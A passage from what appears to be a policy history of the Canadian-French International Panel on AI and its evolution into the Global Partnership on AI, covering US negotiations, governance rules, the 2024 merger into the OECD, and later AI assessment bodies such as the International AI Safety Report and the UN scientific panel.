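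There is also a reasonable case for involving governments closely. They are more likely to act on a report they asked for, about a question they face, than on one they didn't request. Line-by-line approval strengthens their commitment, since a government that has agreed to every sentence of a summary will find it embarrassing to dispute the science later. Elected governments also have a claim to be involved that experts and companies lack. In his November speech, Macron complained that the dominant internet companies "are not democratically elected", and he wanted a path between leaving the internet to them and the state control he associated with China.

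The IPCC's record only partly supports this case. Governments invited the IPCC to write its report on 1.5°C of warming when they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, and they approved its summary in October 2018. But on 8 December, two days after the Montreal conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the UN climate talks in Poland "welcome" the report. Governments find it harder to ignore a report they have commissioned and approved, but they are not obliged to accept it.

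Under the French draft, participating countries would have committed in advance to take account of the panel's findings and to support them. This was meant to secure acceptance of the findings, but it could easily have backfired, because governments that had to support conclusions they hadn't yet seen would have had a strong reason to control who wrote them.

Neither Canada nor France seems to have answered *Nature* directly. The closest thing to a reply came a month later, when Bertrand Pailhès, who coordinated France's AI strategy, appeared before a parliamentary committee. By then the project had become the Global Partnership on AI, but he still called it the "GIEC" (the French acronym for the IPCC) of artificial intelligence. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle* (2019) records him saying it would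 provide independent world expertise to inform democratic debate and the direction of the technology, but he did not explain what would make it independent. Macron, speaking in Paris on 30 October, was more worried about other people's influence than about his own government's. Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019) reported him saying it was "impossible to leave the floor to private players" or to governments that did not share "our common values".

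Later bodies have separated the two roles more clearly. For the interim international report on AI safety, 30 countries, the EU and the UN named an advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote the report were free to decide its content, according to the UK government's *Rapport scientifique international sur la sécurité de l'IA avancée*. In *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), Mila, the Montreal research institute whose founder chaired the work, describes the full report as inspired by the IPCC, but the process omits the IPCC's most political step, line-by-line approval. Though he runs AI businesses, Suleyman also asked for an "independent, expert-led body" in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*.

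According to Mila, the 40 members of the UN's panel serve in a personal capacity and not for any government, company or institution. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) still object, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, that the panel has not yet settled what its independence means, how to secure it or how to demonstrate it to outsiders.

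## How did the panel become the Global Partnership on AI?

Canada and France intended to launch the panel at the G7 leaders' summit in Biarritz, France, in August 2019, but it did not launch until 15 June 2020. By then the body had a new name, a different set of principles and a mission centred on practical projects. The United States had opposed it but joined as a founding member.

### The declaration of May 2019

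On 16 May 2019, after a meeting of G7 digital ministers, Bains and Cédric O, France's digital minister, published a draft declaration in Paris for potential members to discuss. In the Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), participants would commit to ten values:

- human-centric and ethical AI, grounded in human rights
- a multistakeholder approach
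- innovation, growth and well-being
- the UN's sustainable development goals for 2030
- diversity and inclusion
- transparency and openness
- trust and accountability
- democratic values and institutions
- narrower digital divides
- international scientific collaboration

Most of these are as broad as the G7's earlier language, but some of the explanations are more specific. Under transparency, participants would encourage investment in open datasets, open models and open source software "wherever possible". The explanation of democratic values lists the free market with the rule of law and freedom of the press, a list that China's government would have been very unlikely to sign.

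The drafters accepted that the values might conflict and left participants to "prioritize their efforts as appropriate". A government could therefore cite openness to justify releasing health records to researchers, or privacy to justify withholding them, without breaking its commitment.

The panel's purpose also widened, from guiding the responsible adoption of AI, as it had been in December, to guiding "development, use and adoption". This made it a little easier for the panel to question whether some systems were worth building. Participants would review the declaration and the panel's governance within three years of the launch.

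The steering committee, secretariat and yearly expert plenary were the same as in the French draft fact sheet, and each working group would take one topic. The Government of Canada said that Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest. The United States was the only G7 member missing.

The OECD adopted its own AI principles that same month, with American support, and GPAI's founding members later committed themselves to those principles rather than to the ten values.

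### Biarritz and the new name

The leaders at Biarritz did not launch the panel. In the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), dated 26 August, they and the leaders of Australia, Chile, India and South Africa wrote only that they "acknowledge" the Global Partnership on AI, "as well as other related initiatives". They said they would "continue to explore" the panel's aim of sharing "multidisciplinary research results". They were warmer about the OECD and "welcomed" its willingness to support their work. They set no launch date and did not say who would join.

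The Biarritz text already uses the new name, so the change came between 16 May and 26 August 2019. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) attributes it to American membership, saying the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC and climate change. The United States joined nine months after Biarritz, so the timing is wrong, but the motive could still be right. Trump issued the Biarritz text with the other leaders, and his officials could have objected to the old name while negotiating it. Canada and France don't seem to have explained the change publicly, so this remains a plausible account from a single source.

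From 28 to 30 October that year, France held a Global Forum on AI for Humanity in Paris, with about 450 participants from 24 countries, most of them academics. Malik Ghallab, a co-organiser, said in CNRS Le Journal's *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable* that the IPCC had inspired GPAI but GPAI would probably work differently. He described a permanent secretariat, a council of governments, a steering committee, working groups and yearly plenaries. He did not mention any procedure for assessing research, which is the core of the IPCC's work.

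At the forum, Macron announced that GPAI would have expert centres in Paris and Montreal and a secretariat at the OECD. Science|Business reported that by mid-November planners also had four working groups in mind. It was less clear who was taking part. Japan had expressed interest in May, but Koichi Akaishi, its vice minister for innovation policy, said his government had not joined the negotiations because the idea was "not so clear for us at the moment".

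### Why the United States stayed out, then joined

The United States had accepted the G7's general statements on AI in 2018, but it did not want this new body. In January 2020, WIRED (2020) reported that the other six G7 members supported it and were meeting every two weeks. Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, objected that the group could be "too heavy-handed" and hold back AI development, and that it would duplicate the work of the OECD, which already had AI principles and a network of expert advisers.

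The second objection was the stronger one, and it looks stronger still now that the OECD has absorbed GPAI. The first is harder to assess. GPAI could not have bound any government or regulated any company, but non-binding advice can still have effects, as one respondent to the Montreal accountability consultation had pointed out about voluntary guidelines. Cédric O's reply probably did little to reassure the Americans. He told WIRED that to keep a "Chinese model" of AI surveillance out of Western countries, "you need to set up some rules that must be common".

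By May 2020, the US government was using the comparison with China as a reason to join GPAI. The United States held the G7 presidency that year, and at a virtual meeting of science and technology ministers on 28 May, the G7 countries agreed to launch GPAI. The day before, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), an extract from a Wall Street Journal opinion article, said the Chinese Communist Party was reportedly using AI to punish critics of its pandemic response. It presented GPAI as a chance for democracies to shape AI around rights and shared values.

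Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, explained the decision in several interviews. In the South China Morning Post's *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China*, he acknowledged the administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements but called this one important as a check on China's approach. He told Fox News, in *US technology chief warns China twisting AI to target critics*, that China would not be able to join. He also said the original plan had been "overly focused on regulation", with too little attention to research and commercialisation.

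Kratsios maintained that the United States had won changes to GPAI's scope. He said in Manufacturing Business Technology's *US Joins International AI Panel* that American negotiators had worked hard to establish that GPAI would not be a "standard-setting or policy-making body". There is some evidence for this, since the December 2018 mandate had the panel "guide AI policy development" and the founding members dropped that phrase in 2020.

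Other features that suited the United States, including the OECD secretariat and a working group on innovation and commercialisation, were already in place while it was still refusing to join. Canada and France may have added them to persuade it, but they weren't enough in 2019. Rivalry with China, which the pandemic intensified, therefore seems at least as important as the changes in scope.

### The launch in June 2020

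GPAI formally launched on 15 June with its *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), although the ministers' agreement in May had led some outlets to report that it had already begun. The 15 founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union.

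The OECD hosted the secretariat in Paris, and two centres of expertise supported the working groups. The new centre in Montreal, CEIMIA, supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance. Inria, France's national computer science institute, ran the Paris centre, which supported the groups on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation. The members also asked the experts to investigate how AI could help countries respond to COVID-19 and recover from it.

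Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning researcher who founded Mila, agreed to co-chair the group on responsible AI. Science|Business called him GPAI's "star recruit" and reported hopes that he would give it immediate credibility. Canada's government committed up to C$15 million over five years, but the other members had not yet said what they would contribute.

Canada hosted the first GPAI summit online in December 2020. Trudeau opened it by warning of the dangers of unbridled digital technology, according to Darpan Magazine's *PM warns of dangers of unchecked AI* (2020). GPAI's governing Council met for the first time on 4 December, and UNESCO became an observer, as India Education Diary reported in *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer*. Macron had wanted UNESCO to support the panel's work on ethics. As an observer, UNESCO could take part in discussions, while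 the OECD ran the secretariat.

### From assessing evidence to running projects

The founding statement is short and leaves much of GPAI's procedure open. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) gives the fullest rules, but the GPAI Council revised it in Tokyo in November 2022, so some of the rules may date from after the launch. The table compares both texts with the mandate that Canada and France announced in Montreal.

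| | Mandate, December 2018 | Founding statement, June 2020 | Terms of reference, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Guide responsible adoption of AI and the development of AI policy | Guide responsible development and use; "bridge the gap between theory and practice" | Guide responsible adoption; apply the OECD principles, not develop norms or policy |
| Membership | Not specified | 14 countries and the EU, with others to follow | Countries and the EU, if they endorse the OECD principles |
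| Who sets the work | Members request reports | Four themes named; no approval procedure | Experts propose projects; member governments approve them |
| Output | Reports and assessments | Research and "applied activities" | Reports, tools, datasets and practical recommendations |
| Secretariat | No host named | OECD, with centres in Montreal and Paris | OECD, with expert support centres |

The largest change was from assessing evidence to running projects. An assessment of AI in hiring, for example, would review the published studies and their reliability to inform governments. A project on the same subject might produce a useful dataset for testing hiring software for bias, but it wouldn't show whether the evidence as a whole supports using the software. By November 2020, GPAI was describing itself as "project-oriented" in its slides (*General Introduction*, 2020).

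GPAI's terms of reference kept the aim of assessment, but GPAI was not organised to carry it out. Its listed tasks include assessing what science, engineering and social research have found about AI's impacts, along with options for "adaptation and mitigation", in a way that is "comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent". This wording closely follows the IPCC's own governing principles, including the vocabulary of climate policy. But the terms of reference contain no procedure for such an assessment. The closest thing is an annual report, in which the experts would summarise their working groups' output and assess "key AI developments and trends".

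The rules filled some of the gaps in the 2018 mandate. Each member could nominate up to three experts, and other experts could nominate themselves. A council of member governments appointed them for three-year terms, but they served as individuals and had to declare they had no conflicts of interest. Every publication had to carry a notice of whose views it represented, so experts could reach conclusions that governments did not share.

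Governments kept control of which questions the partnership studied. Ministers approved the themes, and government representatives approved each year's projects. If a member objected, a two-thirds majority could overrule it, so no single government could veto a topic that embarrassed it. The members excluded national defence altogether.

### What went wrong, and the move into the OECD

GPAI's clearest success was in recruiting members. It had 29 by 2024, including Argentina, Brazil and Senegal. Brookings calls this an impressive diplomatic achievement but is critical of almost everything else, and finds "a dearth of useful outputs". It gives three reasons:

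- **Control.** The Montreal and Paris centres oversaw the substantive work, so other members felt that GPAI belonged to its two founders.
- **Money.** Governments find it very difficult to fund another government's research centre. GPAI had attracted members by keeping contributions minimal, voluntary or in kind, and the resulting uncertainty led to frequent staff turnover.
- **Mission.** Experts joined in the belief that they would recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted that policy was for governments to make elsewhere and that GPAI should supply practical tools.

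The limits that later frustrated the experts came from the negotiations, and Kratsios described them as conditions of American membership. Without them, the United States, which was home to most of the leading AI companies, would probably not have joined GPAI at the start.

Brookings should be treated with some caution because it gives the wrong years for both the Canadian and French G7 presidencies and strongly favours the merger with the OECD. GPAI's own papers don't confirm Brookings' judgment of the outputs, but they show a dispute over how to run the organisation. In a concept note on its future, GPAI (2024) explained that the agreement between Canada, France and the OECD on hosting the secretariat was due to end in December 2023. Members failed to negotiate a new one that year, so they extended the old agreement by six months, to 30 June 2024.

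A working group of 18 members then considered whether to keep GPAI's structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or to combine GPAI with the OECD's work on AI. On 7 March 2024, the members' representatives chose to combine them. They approved the detailed plan on 26 June and gave ministers two days to object, with silence counting as approval. The OECD's secretary-general announced the merger in July.

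The result was an "integrated partnership" of 44 countries that kept the GPAI name. OECD members and the six GPAI countries outside the OECD would take part as equals, which addressed the complaint about the founders' control. GPAI's experts and the OECD's expert network would form a single community. The centres in Montreal and Paris, and a newer one in Tokyo, could propose and lead projects but could not vote in the plenary, the main decision-making body.

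The merger also gave governments more power over the findings. Under the plan, the plenary decides by consensus and must approve any work before it can carry the GPAI name. In principle, any one of the 44 governments could keep the name off a report. The 2022 rules had allowed experts to publish under a disclaimer. GPAI probably gained a steadier budget and a direct route into OECD policy but lost some independence.

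At the start of 2025, GPAI was therefore a brand for the OECD's joint work on AI and no longer an organisation with its own governing structure. Under the plan, Serbia would co-chair the plenary that year, and members would choose the chairs annually afterwards.

### Who took up the assessment role

Two later bodies do work much closer to what Macron had described in 2018. The UK government convened the first, the group of experts behind the International AI Safety Report, after its 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, who had co-chaired GPAI's group on responsible AI, also chaired this group. The experts assess published research, as the IPCC does, but concentrate on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI and cover much less than the six perspectives Canada and France had listed.

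The UN's scientific panel on AI has a wider remit and draws on a far wider range of countries. It began with the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024, according to Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy*. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres said the panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality", a subject that was not among the themes Canada and France had suggested in Montreal. Kratsios, who led the American delegation at the same summit, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to SpaceDaily.
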